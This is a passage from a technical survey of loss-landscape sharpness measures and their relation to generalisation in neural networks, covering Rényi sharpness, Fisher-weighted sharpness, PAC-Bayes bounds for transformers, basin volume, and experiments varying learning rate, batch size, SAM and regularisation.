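In *Rényi Sharpness*, Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025) measure how evenly the loss's curvature is spread across directions, whereas λmax measures only the largest curvature and the trace only the total. They argue that a network generalises well when the curvature is about equal in all directions, because then no direction exists in which a small change to the weights raises the loss far more than in the others.

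Let λ₁, …, λₙ be the eigenvalues of the Hessian for one layer, and let pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + … + λₙ) be each direction's share of the total curvature. The Rényi entropy of these shares is

H_α = (1/(1 − α)) × ln(p₁^α + … + pₙ^α),

where α is a positive number other than 1 that the user chooses. Entropy is highest when all shares are equal. Rényi sharpness is −H_α, so an even spectrum counts as flat. With α = 0.5, four eigenvalues of 1 give a sharpness of −1.39, while the eigenvalues 97, 1, 1 and 1 give −0.50, which counts as sharper. A small α gives more weight to the many minor eigenvalues, and a large α to the few dominant ones.

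Multiplying a layer's weights by c divides all its Hessian eigenvalues by c². Each eigenvalue's share of the total stays the same, and so does Rényi sharpness if it is computed layer by layer. Matrix exchanges in attention can still change it. In the two-by-two example, the Hessian with respect to Q has four eigenvalues of 1 before the exchange, and two of 10.9 and two of 0.09 after it. Rényi sharpness with α = 0.5 rises from −1.39 to −0.86, so da Silva and colleagues' objection to adaptive sharpness applies here too.

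Rényi sharpness also does not depend on how curved the loss is overall. Four eigenvalues of 100 get the same score as four eigenvalues of 1. A layer with a curvature of 0.001 in one direction and none in any other is almost perfectly flat by λmax or the trace, but its Rényi sharpness is 0, the highest possible. Zhang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that rescaling can give a layer any trace. But adaptive sharpness and relative flatness multiply curvature by squared weight size, which keeps the overall amount of curvature and is still unaffected by rescaling. A strong correlation for Rényi sharpness would therefore support a claim about how evenly curvature is spread across directions, but would be little evidence about whether the training loss rises slowly around good solutions.

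In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNets and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and ResNets on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Rényi sharpness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss) than the trace, the Fisher–Rao norm, a PAC-Bayes measure, the size of the weights, and both worst-case and adaptive sharpness did. Older measures had also done fairly well on most of these small image tasks.

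### Fisher-weighted sharpness and a formula for convolutional networks

Two measures from 2026 keep the overall amount of curvature. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, use the trace of G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian and G, the Fisher information matrix, measures how much each change in the weights affects the network's predicted probabilities. The trace compares the rise in loss with the change in predictions. The authors prove that it does not depend on how the weights are parameterised, but their proof assumes that G has an inverse. G has no inverse when the weights can be rescaled without changing the predictions, as in the two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x.

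In practice, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal of G and add a small constant, and they acknowledge that this version is only approximately invariant. They report that it tracked generalisation on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the ordinary trace did not.

Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, adapt relative flatness to convolutional networks, for which the usual calculation is very expensive. Many of these networks end with a convolution whose outputs are averaged over the whole image and then turned into class probabilities. For this design they derive the trace exactly. For one training image it is

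trace = ‖φ‖² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_K(1 − p_K)],

where φ is the average input to the last convolution and p₁, …, p_K are the predicted class probabilities. They combine this with the layer's weights, as relative flatness requires, and report a strong positive correlation with the generalisation gap across families of convolutional networks.

The formula also shows the confidence problem. With two classes, the bracket is 0.18 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 0.002 if it gives 0.999. Before the weights are taken into account, the more confident network looks 90 times flatter, even if both networks classify every image alike. The formula describes the end of a convolutional network, so it has no bearing on whether sharpness predicts anything for transformers.

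### Sharpness combined with the size of the weights

Another approach is to combine sharpness with the size of the weights instead of using sharpness alone as a predictor, as the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues already does. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) applies the same kind of bound to small transformers that learn functions of bit strings. Rescaling often lowers one of the two quantities and raises the other, so their combination is harder to manipulate than sharpness alone.

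They write each function as a weighted sum of parity checks, where a parity check asks whether a certain set of bits contains an even number of ones. Let ω be the number of checks and D the number of bits in each. The argument then has two parts:

1. They build a transformer by hand that computes the function exactly. Its Hessian has a trace of at most a constant times ωD³, and they also bound the size of its weights.
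2. They consider any trained transformer that fits the training data perfectly and has both a smaller weight norm and a smaller sharpness than the hand-built one. The PAC-Bayes bound for the hand-built network then holds for the trained one as well.

With m training examples and random noise of width σ on the weights, the bound on the test loss has the form

σ² × (sharpness limit) + constant × √[((norm limit)/(2σ²) + ln(1/δ)) / m],

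which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound makes functions with many checks, or with checks on many bits, harder to learn. It also offers a reason why writing out intermediate steps helps. For a single check on a whole string of T bits, the bound grows exponentially with T if the model has to answer at once, but only linearly if it works through the string step by step.

Training is not guaranteed to find a network that meets the condition in part 2, so Lintilhac and Shaikh assume that it does and test this by experiment. Their trained networks had norms and sharpness about a hundred times lower than those of the hand-built network. For ten checks on pairs of bits in strings of 20, the bound becomes informative at 8,192 training examples if part of the sharpness term is measured on the hand-built network. A version derived entirely mathematically, without measurements, needs about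 two billion examples.

This gives flatness, together with small weights, a clear role in one kind of transformer. It does not restore sharpness as a way to rank models, because all the trained networks satisfy the upper limit by a factor of a hundred, so the limit cannot be used to tell which of them is best.

### How far can the new correlations be trusted?

Geodesic sharpness was designed after adaptive sharpness had failed, and it was tested on some of the same models. This is not a fault in itself, since the attention exchanges are a mathematical fact and were not invented to suit the data, but the researchers still had choices to make. Computing the relative version means inverting QᵀQ, which can be numerically unstable, so they add a small constant first. They tried four values of this constant on the BERT models and got τ from 0.21 to 0.28, and their main results use the highest.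 With 35 models, an unrelated measure would have a τ between about −0.23 and 0.23 in 95% of cases, so whether this version falls outside that range depends on the constant. The version based on QKᵀ is further above the range, at 0.38.

For each case, Zhang and colleagues varied α and plotted the value that gave the highest correlation. They also picked the best of 13 radii for each of the rival measures, SAM's worst-case sharpness and adaptive sharpness, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The correlations are probably too high for all the measures, though, because a user with new models would have to fix α or the radius beforehand. Zhang and colleagues suggest using α = 0.5 if the eigenvalues form several separate clusters, and α = 1.5 if there are only a few large ones among many near zero. This rule agreed with the best α in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. The natural next step is to fix α by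 the rule, fix the layer, and test the measure on models that were not used to make those choices.

The existing pools of models already allow a rough version of that test for geodesic sharpness. Sharper models tend to generalise better in the CLIP pool and worse in the BERT pool, so a rule learned from either pool would rank most pairs in the other wrongly.

The new correlations are with the generalisation gap, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues mainly used test error. A model with a small gap can still make many mistakes. When the gap is a difference in *loss*, as it is for Rényi sharpness, the model's confidence alone can alter it. Doubling all of a classifier's logits does not change its test error, but roughly doubles the loss on images it confidently misclassifies. A measure could therefore predict the gap well and still be of little help in choosing a model.

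Even if a positive correlation held on new pools of trained models and predicted test error, the training settings could affect both sharpness and generalisation. Zhang and colleagues go further by training networks with a penalty based on Rényi sharpness. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, average test accuracy was 92.68% with SGD, 93.44% with SAM and 93.69% with the penalty. For a larger ResNet on TinyImageNet, the accuracies were 59.62%, 60.70% and 63.33%. But computing the Hessian at every step would be too slow, so the penalty uses the squared entries of the gradient instead. It rewards gradients that are spread evenly over the weights, so the accuracy gains do not show that a more even Hessian produced them.

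## Why does the right sharpness measure depend on the data?

Geodesic sharpness correlated negatively with the generalisation gap on the CLIP models and positively on the BERT models. This may be because the property that helps a network generalise differs between data sets, so that no single measure can track it on all of them. Andriushchenko and colleagues work this out for a model simple enough to solve by hand.

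### A network with an exact answer

A diagonal linear network takes d input features and predicts β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, where each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two trained weights, uᵢ and vᵢ. With a single feature, this is the two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x. Multiplying uᵢ and dividing vᵢ by the same number changes no prediction.

Let the rows of X hold the training inputs, let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors, and suppose the data are whitened, meaning that XᵀX is the identity matrix. At a minimum with zero loss, the Hessian then splits into two-by-two blocks, one per feature. The block for feature i has vᵢ² and uᵢ² on its diagonal and uᵢvᵢ off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are uᵢ² + vᵢ² and 0. The trace is the sum of uᵢ² + vᵢ² over all features, and λmax is the largest of these values. Rescaling the weights changes both.

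Andriushchenko and colleagues remove this dependence by scaling the disturbances. The weight uᵢ moves in proportion to √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|), and vᵢ in proportion to √(|vᵢ|/|uᵢ|). (Their paper prints these two factors the other way round, but only this order gives the result they state.) For small ρ, the calculation then runs as follows:

1. The scaling multiplies the curvature along uᵢ by |uᵢ|/|vᵢ|, which gives vᵢ² × |uᵢ|/|vᵢ| = |uᵢvᵢ| = |βᵢ|. The curvature along vᵢ also becomes |βᵢ|.
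2. Average-case sharpness is ½ρ² times the sum of these curvatures. Each feature contributes |βᵢ| twice, so the result is ρ²(|β₁| + … + |β_d|). Mathematicians write this sum as ‖β‖₁.
3. The two scaling factors multiply to 1, so the mixed entries of each block stay at βᵢ. A block with |βᵢ| on the diagonal and βᵢ elsewhere has eigenvalues 2|βᵢ| and 0.
4. Worst-case sharpness is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue, which gives ρ² times the largest |βᵢ|, written ‖β‖∞.

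Both results depend only on β, so rescaling cannot affect them, but they can still rank the same two networks in opposite orders. The table compares a sparse β, which uses one feature, with an even β, which uses all four equally. The measure in the last row scales each disturbance by the size of its weight, as the usual adaptive sharpness does. This turns ‖β‖₁ into the sum of the squared coefficients.

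| Measure, divided by ρ² | β = (1, 0, 0, 0) | β = (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | Flatter network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case, ‖β‖₁ | 1 | 1.6 | Sparse |
| Worst-case, ‖β‖∞ | 1 | 0.4 | Even |
| Average-case, usual adaptive scaling | 1 | 0.64 | Even |

If 3x₁ = 2(x₂ + x₃ + x₄) for every training input, both networks make the same predictions on the training set, so the training data can't show which is right. On a new input (0, 1, 1, 1), the sparse network predicts 0 and the even one predicts 1.2. If only the first feature matters, the sparse network is right, and ‖β‖₁ favours it. If all four features matter equally, the even network is right, and ‖β‖∞ favours it. A user therefore has to know something about the true relationship before choosing the measure.

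The formulas are only approximate when there are several networks to compare, because with exactly whitened data Xβ = y has at most one solution, β = Xᵀy. Several solutions can exist when the data are not whitened, for instance when there are fewer examples than features. The average-case formula is more robust because it only needs each feature to have a sum of squares of 1, while the worst-case formula also needs the products of different features to sum to zero over the examples.

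Andriushchenko and colleagues checked the argument on 200 diagonal networks with 200 features, where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. They varied the learning rate and the random starting weights and trained every network to a loss of 0.00001. The rescaled average-case measure closely matched ‖β‖₁ and correlated with test loss better than the ordinary trace did. Its τ was about 0.8, which means it put about nine in ten pairs of networks in the same order as test loss did. The rescaled λmax could even decrease as the rescaled trace increased.

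In this experiment, the researchers knew that the ground truth was sparse, so they could choose a sharpness measure that suited it. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, nobody knows which property of the network corresponds to ‖β‖₁, and the researchers consider it extremely challenging to find out.

### SGD and Adam lower different kinds of sharpness

Optimisers also differ in which sharpness measure they reduce. In a common theoretical setting with random noise in the labels, SGD drifts along the connected set of minima after fitting the data, towards a smaller trace of the Hessian. This takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η². Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, prove that Adam instead drifts towards a smaller sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries.

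In the diagonal network, the Hessian's diagonal entries are vᵢ² and uᵢ², so SGD lowers the sum of uᵢ² + vᵢ², and Adam lowers the sum of |uᵢ| + |vᵢ|. For a given β, both sums are smallest when |uᵢ| = |vᵢ|. SGD's sum is then 2‖β‖₁, which is 2 for the sparse network and 3.2 for the even one. Adam's is twice the sum of √|βᵢ|, which is 2 for the sparse network and about 5.1 for the even one. Adam therefore favours sparse solutions more strongly, and in Li and colleagues' experiments it recovered a sparse ground truth from less data than SGD needed.

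Adam had no such advantage over SGD in deep matrix factorisation, where a network multiplies several weight matrices to reproduce a target matrix. The target is simple in a different way here, because it has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few. Li and colleagues think the likely reason for the result is that Adam's sharpness measure does not favour low rank. A matrix full of ones, for example, has rank one but contains no zeros, so a preference for zeros does not help to find it.

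For low-rank problems, *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) suggests that flat minima may generalise well only because they lie close to the solutions with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's stretching factors, and minimising it provably recovers low-rank matrices under suitable conditions. If this explanation is right, flatness helps on these problems because it accompanies low rank, the kind of simplicity their data have, and one should not expect it to help on data that are simple in some other way.

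### Moving two classes closer together

Sharpness can also rise because the task demands more precision. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small three-layer networks to classify 100 points lying on two circles, one inside the other, with one class per circle. They moved the classes closer together by increasing the ratio of the inner radius to the outer one from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. At each ratio they trained 100 networks, reusing the same 100 sets of starting weights and the same order of training data.

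The Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness both rose as the circles approached each other, which means the minima became sharper, but every network still classified every training and test point correctly. The sharpening makes sense because a boundary that must pass through a narrow gap leaves less room for error in the weights.

For comparison, the researchers kept the original circles but gave each point a random label with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. They trained the networks for 20,000 epochs instead of 300 to fit these labels. Test accuracy generally fell as the share of random labels grew, and the minima were much sharper than those for the closer circles, by orders of magnitude when measured by relative flatness. A minimum can therefore be sharp because the network has memorised noise or because the correct boundary is tight.

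The experiment shows that no fixed level of sharpness marks a network as good or bad. It is weaker evidence about the usual claim, which compares different minima of the *same* training loss, because each spacing of the circles gives a different loss. Test accuracy was also at its maximum throughout, so it could not reveal any advantage for the flatter networks. Part of the rise in sharpness may come from lower confidence, since a network trained for 300 epochs probably makes less confident predictions when the classes nearly touch, and both measures rate less confident networks as sharper.

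Mason-Williams and colleagues saw a similar dependence on the task in regression. They fitted networks to standard optimisation test functions, some with a gently curved minimum and some with a very steep one. The sharpness of the trained networks varied with the function even when the final loss was the same. In their larger experiments on images, some regularised networks were both sharper and more accurate than unregularised ones started from the same weights.

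### More training data, smaller basins

Varying the size of the training set gives a cleaner test, because one can compare networks on the same loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, by Fan, Sandlund and Ko, makes this comparison using basin volume, the size of the region of weights around a minimum in which the training loss stays below a threshold, usually 0.1. A basin twice as wide along every one of N weights has 2ᴺ times the volume. Some researchers argue for the volume hypothesis, that training finds networks that generalise because their basins take up far more of the weight space than other basins do.

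To estimate the volume around a trained network, the researchers:

1. draw 500 random directions in the space of weights, scaled to the size of the weights in each part of the network,
2. move along each direction until the training loss passes the threshold, and record the distance r,
3. average rᴺ over the directions and multiply by the volume of a ball of radius 1 in N dimensions.

This estimate of basin size is crude. It includes only weights that one can reach from the minimum in a straight line without leaving the basin, whereas Dinh and colleagues showed that the full basin is often infinite. The longest distances also dominate the average. In a network with 1,000 weights, a direction in which the basin extends 1% further contributes about 21,000 times as much. Fan and colleagues therefore compare only the relative sizes of basins for the same architecture. On image data, the differences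 were far larger than the likely errors, and the trends were the same when they used only 50 directions.

They trained networks on different amounts of data, then measured the basin around each one using the loss on a small data set. A simple network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images reached 97.7% test accuracy, against 67.5% for one trained on 60 images. The network trained on all the images had the smaller basin when measured on the loss of those 60 images. Its basin was also narrower by most other summaries of the 500 distances, including the mean and the minimum, so the result does not depend on the volume formula. CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

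So the network that was flatter on the small data set's loss generalised much worse. The researchers' explanation is that solutions that generalise very well already exist as minima of that loss, but their basins are so small that training practically never reaches them. In their account, additional images raise the loss of the mediocre solutions in the large basins, and those basins shrink or vanish until the solutions that generalise well have the largest ones left. On image data, the longest distance r shrank roughly as a power of the number of examples. For the simple networks, ten times as much data cut r by about a third on MNIST and by more than half on CIFAR-10.

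The vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k fit this pattern, since they had higher worst-case sharpness and generalised better. But training set size cannot explain the weak correlations within each pool of models, because models in the same pool shared their training data.

Sharper minima do not always generalise better, either. The researchers also took 6,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and added examples with wrong labels. Networks trained on the mixture still fitted the original images but generalised badly, and their basins were almost always smaller than those of normally trained networks. Adding about 3% more images, with wrong labels, was enough to make a noticeable difference. The few networks whose basins were not smaller came from CIFAR-10 runs with little mislabelled data, and the researchers attributed these exceptions to the networks' low accuracy and to errors in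 the volume estimate. Adding examples leads to smaller basins whether their labels are right or wrong, but only correctly labelled examples improve test accuracy.

When the researchers held the data fixed and changed only the batch size, networks with larger basins had higher test accuracy, as in the work of Keskar and colleagues. Flatness can therefore help to compare networks trained on the same data, but training on more data improves generalisation while leading to sharper minima.

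The pattern does not always hold. For points on a spiral (the "swiss roll" data set) and for modular arithmetic, networks trained on enough data no longer had the largest basins on their own loss, although the gaps were about as large as the differences between random seeds. In modular arithmetic, basins also shrank during grokking, when test accuracy improves long after the network has fitted the training data.

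### Inputs that a flat network can memorise

Two theoretical papers examine which inputs allow flatness to guarantee a small generalisation gap. Both study ReLU networks with one hidden layer and squared loss, and count a network as flat if λmax is at most 2/η, the stability limit of gradient descent with learning rate η. Squared loss penalises outputs that overshoot the target, so the problem with growing confidence that Qiao and Wang describe does not arise.

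Flatness limits such a network through its hidden units. Define the size of a unit as the length of its incoming weight vector times the absolute value of its outgoing weight, and multiply this size by a charge g, which depends on the data. The sum over all units is at most

1/η − ½ + (R + 1)√(2L),

where L is the training loss and no input is longer than R. With η = 0.4 and zero loss, the limit is 2. The charge g contains the *square* of the fraction of training examples that switch the unit on. For a unit that responds to half the examples, this factor is 0.25, and for one that responds to 1% of them it is 0.0001. If the other factors in g are equal, flatness allows the second unit to be 2,500 times as large. A flat network can therefore memorise labels with many large units that each respond to only a few examples, provided that the inputs make it possible to single out a few examples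 at a time.

Flat networks can generalise poorly when inputs are high-dimensional. For inputs spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* that the generalisation gap of flat networks shrinks as the number of examples n grows, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), up to a constant. At that rate, halving the gap takes 32 times as many examples for d = 9, and about 10¹⁵ times as many for d = 99. The rate is slow because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface, where a single unit can cut off a thin cap containing very few points.

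The researchers call this "neural shattering" and observed it in trained networks. In one experiment, gradient descent with a large learning rate produced units that had large weights and responded to very few inputs, and the mean squared error was about 1.1. Penalising the squared weights reduced the error to about 0.06. Networks with small weights provably avoid the exponential dependence on d, so weight size is a better guide than flatness on such data.

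The shape of the data matters as much as the number of dimensions, according to Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*. If all the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, one can separate each point from all the others with a single cut. A network with at most one hidden unit per example can then fit *any* labels between −D and D, with

λmax ≤ 1 + (D² + 2)/n.

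For 1,000 examples and labels of ±1, this limit is 1.003, so even a learning rate of 1.9 would allow such a network. A bound based on λmax gives no useful guarantee for these data, because it must also hold for networks that have memorised pure noise. If the inputs are instead spread through the ball, the guarantee weakens steadily as they concentrate near its surface.

Inputs near a few lines or planes have the opposite effect. The researchers prove that if the inputs lie in several flat pieces of dimension m inside a d-dimensional space, the gap of flat networks shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The exponent does not depend on d. A hidden unit can cut a line in only one place, so it cannot easily isolate a point in the middle. The rate is slow even for lines (m = 1), where halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples.

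To test the contrast, they trained networks in 50 dimensions on noisy labels, with inputs either on a sphere or on 20 lines. They measured the squared difference between each network's outputs and the noise-free answers at the training points. With a noise variance of 1, the difference was 0.07 on the lines and 1.02 on the sphere, so the sphere network had memorised almost all the noise. Most units in the sphere network responded to less than 10% of the inputs, while many units in the line network responded to 10% to 40%.

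Real images seem to behave more like the lines. The researchers used the same function to label 30,000 MNIST images and 30,000 random Gaussian inputs. Gradient descent soon fitted the noise on the Gaussian inputs, but on MNIST it resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps. This suggests that flatness is more informative about generalisation on natural images than on high-dimensional noise, although the theorems cover only shallow networks.

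### When labels depend on a few directions

Structure in the labels can also make flatness informative. In a multi-index model, the label depends on only a few weighted sums of the input features, such as two weighted sums of 1,000 features. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, study networks with one hidden layer that fit such data perfectly. The inputs are Gaussian, there are about as many examples as features (n = d), and there are at least as many hidden units as examples. The paper measures sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and, so that rescaling doesn't affect the result, uses the lowest trace that any rescaling of a network's units can achieve.

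For ReLU networks, this lowest trace is roughly √d × (|a₁| + … + |a_m|), where aⱼ is the outgoing weight of unit j after its incoming weights are scaled to length 1. The sum is like ‖β‖₁ in the diagonal network, but over hidden units instead of features.

Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling can make any network sharper, but it cannot make every bad network as flat as the best ones. Vardhan and colleagues prove that the trace of any ReLU network that fits the data is at least about √d, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This lower bound rises to about √(dn) for networks that generalise badly because their units point away from the directions that determine the labels. With n = d = 10,000, the two bounds are 100 and 10,000.

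The difference between the two values also shows when flatness bounds become uninformative. Once a bound covers every network with a trace up to about √(dn), it includes networks that fit the training data and fail on new data, so it cannot guarantee generalisation. Earlier bounds are also weak when n is close to d. The upper limit that Liang, Qiao and colleagues prove for the generalisation gap shrinks as n^(−1/(2d+2)). For 100 examples with 100 features this factor is 0.98, so the data hardly tighten the bound.

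Vardhan and colleagues do prove a guarantee for the flattest networks. If the labels come from a sum of functions that each depend on one direction, every network whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has a test loss that shrinks as the number of examples n grows. The guarantee also requires that the network can represent the true function almost exactly and that the noise in the labels is below about 1/√(mn), where m is the number of hidden units. With 10,000 examples and 20,000 units, the noise must be less than a ten-thousandth of the typical size of the labels.

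A network that fits the data perfectly also has to fit the random noise in the labels. According to the researchers, large label noise makes every such network about as sharp as the badly aligned ones, so sharpness no longer distinguishes networks that generalise well from those that generalise badly. Most real data sets have far more noise than the theorem allows.

The guarantee holds for Gaussian inputs but not for every kind of input. Vardhan and colleagues discuss an earlier counterexample in which every input feature is +1 or −1 and the labels depend on only two features, yet some of the flattest networks generalise badly. All such inputs lie on a sphere, so a hyperplane can separate each one from the rest, as in the theorem about memorising arbitrary labels.

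In their own experiments, the researchers used 100 features and 500 examples. They set the incoming weights at 25 levels of alignment with the true directions and computed the flattest outgoing weights that fitted the data. When the labels combined five directions, flatter networks had lower test loss for every activation function they tried. The link between flatness and test loss was weak for ReLU networks when the labels depended on a single direction. It disappeared when the labels depended on 50 directions through a function that such shallow networks cannot represent well, and the flattest solution then had a high test loss.

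These experiments solve for the flattest network directly instead of training one. The guarantee covers only the flattest networks, and nobody has proved that SAM or gradient descent with large steps reaches them, except in a few special models.

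## What happens to test accuracy when training settings change the sharpness?

The theorems about flat networks don't cover how training would reach them. A network's sharpness depends on settings such as the learning rate, so researchers can change a setting and check whether sharpness and test accuracy change together. Kaur and colleagues did this using λmax to measure sharpness, and Mason-Williams and colleagues used three other measures. Both groups found many cases in which the flatter network was no more accurate than the sharper one, or was less accurate. SAM consistently lowered λmax in Kaur and colleagues' experiments but usually raised the measures that Mason-Williams and colleagues used.

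### Five ways to change λmax

Kaur and colleagues ran most of their experiments on VGG-11, a plain convolutional network with 11 layers, without batch normalisation. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with SGD, in batches of 100 or 5,000 images, and stopped each run when the network classified 99% of the training images correctly. Because all the networks fitted the training data about equally well, differences in test accuracy are almost the same as differences in the generalisation gap. The runs for each setting started from the same sets of random weights. The researchers averaged most results over three to five runs and computed λmax on a subset of the training images.

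They first varied the learning rate. With batches of 100, a larger learning rate lowered λmax and raised test accuracy, as the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. With batches of 5,000, a larger learning rate also lowered λmax, which stayed close to the stability limit of 2/η, but test accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain learning rate. They also trained with batches of 200, 500 and all 50,000 images, and found that the benefit of a large learning rate gradually shrank as the batches grew and sometimes reversed.

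The small-batch networks were flatter overall, but in several cases one was much more accurate than a large-batch network with similar λmax. So λmax alone can't explain why small batches and large learning rates help, even if λmax matters only once it is low enough.

In the second experiment, Kaur and colleagues changed the learning rate and the batch size together. A known rule of thumb is that, as long as batches are small, test accuracy stays about the same if both rise by the same factor. They trained with batches of 100, 200 and 500 at learning rates of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025, which keeps the ratio of batch size to learning rate at 20,000. Across these settings, the stability limit 2/η falls from 400 to 80. λmax fell too, within a range of roughly 100 to 250, but test accuracy hardly changed. The same happened at a ratio of 10,000 and with a 32-layer ResNet without batch normalisation.

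This rules out the claim that λmax determines test accuracy among networks trained with small batches, where large learning rates do improve it. Accuracy followed the ratio of batch size to learning rate, which also sets the strength of SGD's implicit penalty on mini-batch gradients. But λmax changed only about twofold here, so a small effect on accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

In the third experiment, the researchers trained with SAM at radii ρ up to 0.1, with learning rates of 0.005 and 0.05. A larger radius lowered λmax with batches of both 100 and 5,000. Accuracy rose with batches of 100, but with batches of 5,000 it did not improve and sometimes fell slightly. The 32-layer ResNet showed the same contrast between batches of 100 and 1,000. SAM's benefit therefore cannot come from a lower λmax alone.

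One exception is VGG-11 with batch normalisation, where SAM did raise accuracy at both batch sizes, although the researchers ran this test with only one random seed. To a first approximation, SAM's update follows the gradient of L(w) + ρ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the loss gradient, so SAM penalises long gradients directly and a high λmax only indirectly.

For dropout, Kaur and colleagues switched to a network with two hidden layers and to Fashion-MNIST. They varied the share of units that dropout switches off from 0 to 70%. As this share rose, λmax generally fell, while test accuracy improved slightly up to 20% and fell at high levels. With batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, for instance, the network with 70% dropout was flatter than the one with 10%, but less accurate. Lowering λmax therefore does not always improve accuracy. The dropout result is the weakest of the five, because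 switching off most of the units could harm a network in ways that outweigh a real benefit from flatness. The differences in accuracy were also small, with all the networks at around 89%.

The last experiment tested whether accuracy can change while λmax stays the same. The researchers trained VGG-11 with and without batch normalisation, and at most learning rates the two versions had about the same λmax. Batch normalisation lowered accuracy at small learning rates and raised it at large ones. With batches of 100 and a small learning rate, it lowered both λmax and accuracy. So training choices can affect accuracy by means other than λmax. However, one can rescale the weights before batch normalisation without changing the outputs, so λmax may not be comparable between the two designs.

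### What the five experiments leave open

The simpler explanation of the five experiments is that λmax has little or no effect on test accuracy in these networks, and that the gain from a large learning rate comes from something else, such as the noise in small batches. The experiments don't rule out an effect. With large batches, for example, a larger learning rate could help by lowering λmax and do equal harm in some other way. But then SAM would also have to do some separate harm that cancelled its benefit, and so would changing the learning rate and batch size together.

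Kaur and colleagues tested only λmax, and they note that their findings may not hold for other measures, such as the trace of the Hessian. λmax measures the curvature in only one of millions of directions, so a setting could lower it while leaving the loss just as sensitive to random changes in the weights. With very large batches, λmax also gives little information beyond the learning rate η, because it stays near 2/η whatever function the network has learned.

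All the networks in these experiments came from ordinary training, so they aren't artificial in the way that Dinh and colleagues' rescaled networks are.

### Six training recipes from the same starting weights

Mason-Williams and colleagues asked whether methods known to improve generalisation also flatten the minimum. They compared six training setups: a baseline without regularisation, one with data augmentation (random crops and horizontal flips), one with weight decay, and each of these three with SAM added. For each of ten random seeds, all six setups started from the same weights and used the training data in the same order. On CIFAR-10, every network trained for 100 epochs with batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001, regardless of the training loss it reached.

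The study used three measures of sharpness. Two were the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, computed for the last layer. The third, a form of average-case sharpness, was the average absolute change in the loss over 100 tiny moves of the weights, divided by the size of the move. For all three, a low value means a flat minimum. The table shows the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy is the sum of the test accuracy and the generalisation gap.

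| Recipe | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness | Average-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 100% | 0.032 | 35 | 0.000014 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.107 | 75 | 0.000058 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.065 | 60 | 0.000034 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 100% | 0.127 | 89 | 0.000087 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 3.94 | 2,903 | 0.19 |
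| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 5.57 | 4,971 | 0.13 |

The baseline was the flattest by every measure and the least accurate. Augmentation with SAM raised test accuracy by almost 19 points and increased the Fisher–Rao norm about 170-fold. It also raised accuracy on artificially corrupted images, such as those with added noise, from 58.6% to 71.4%. Weight decay alone roughly doubled the Fisher–Rao norm without a significant change in accuracy, so a sharper minimum did not guarantee a more accurate network.

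Weight decay had no consistent effect on accuracy in the other experiments, although it raised the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness in all those on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For ResNet-18 with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, it raised accuracy from 85.0% to 87.3%. For VGG-19 with batches of 256 and the same learning rate, it lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 83.6%. If sharpness itself strongly affected test accuracy, weight decay should have changed accuracy more consistently.

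The pattern was similar outside image classification. In a small GPT-2-style network that sorts personal names by country, augmentation raised test accuracy from 87.6% to 88.8% and the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.044 to 0.77.

Flatter networks did have higher test accuracy when only the learning rate and batch size varied. The next table compares the baseline to the most accurate of the six recipes, augmentation plus SAM, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in four settings.

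| Batch size and learning rate | Baseline: test accuracy | Baseline: relative flatness | Augmentation and SAM: test accuracy | Augmentation and SAM: relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 and 0.001 | 72.0% | 35 | 90.8% | 4,971 |
| 128 and 0.001 | 76.7% | 28 | 92.1% | 7,533 |
| 256 and 0.01 | 83.8% | 17 | 93.1% | 1,173 |
| 128 and 0.01 | 85.0% | 9 | 93.3% | 2,354 |

Among the four baselines, the flatter the network, the higher its accuracy. Among the networks with augmentation and SAM, there is no clear order. In every row, the much sharper network is more accurate. Flatness therefore appears to help when only the learning rate and batch size of unregularised networks vary, but appears to hurt when training recipes are compared. Mason-Williams and colleagues call this a case of Simpson's paradox and advise against comparing the sharpness of networks trained with different settings.

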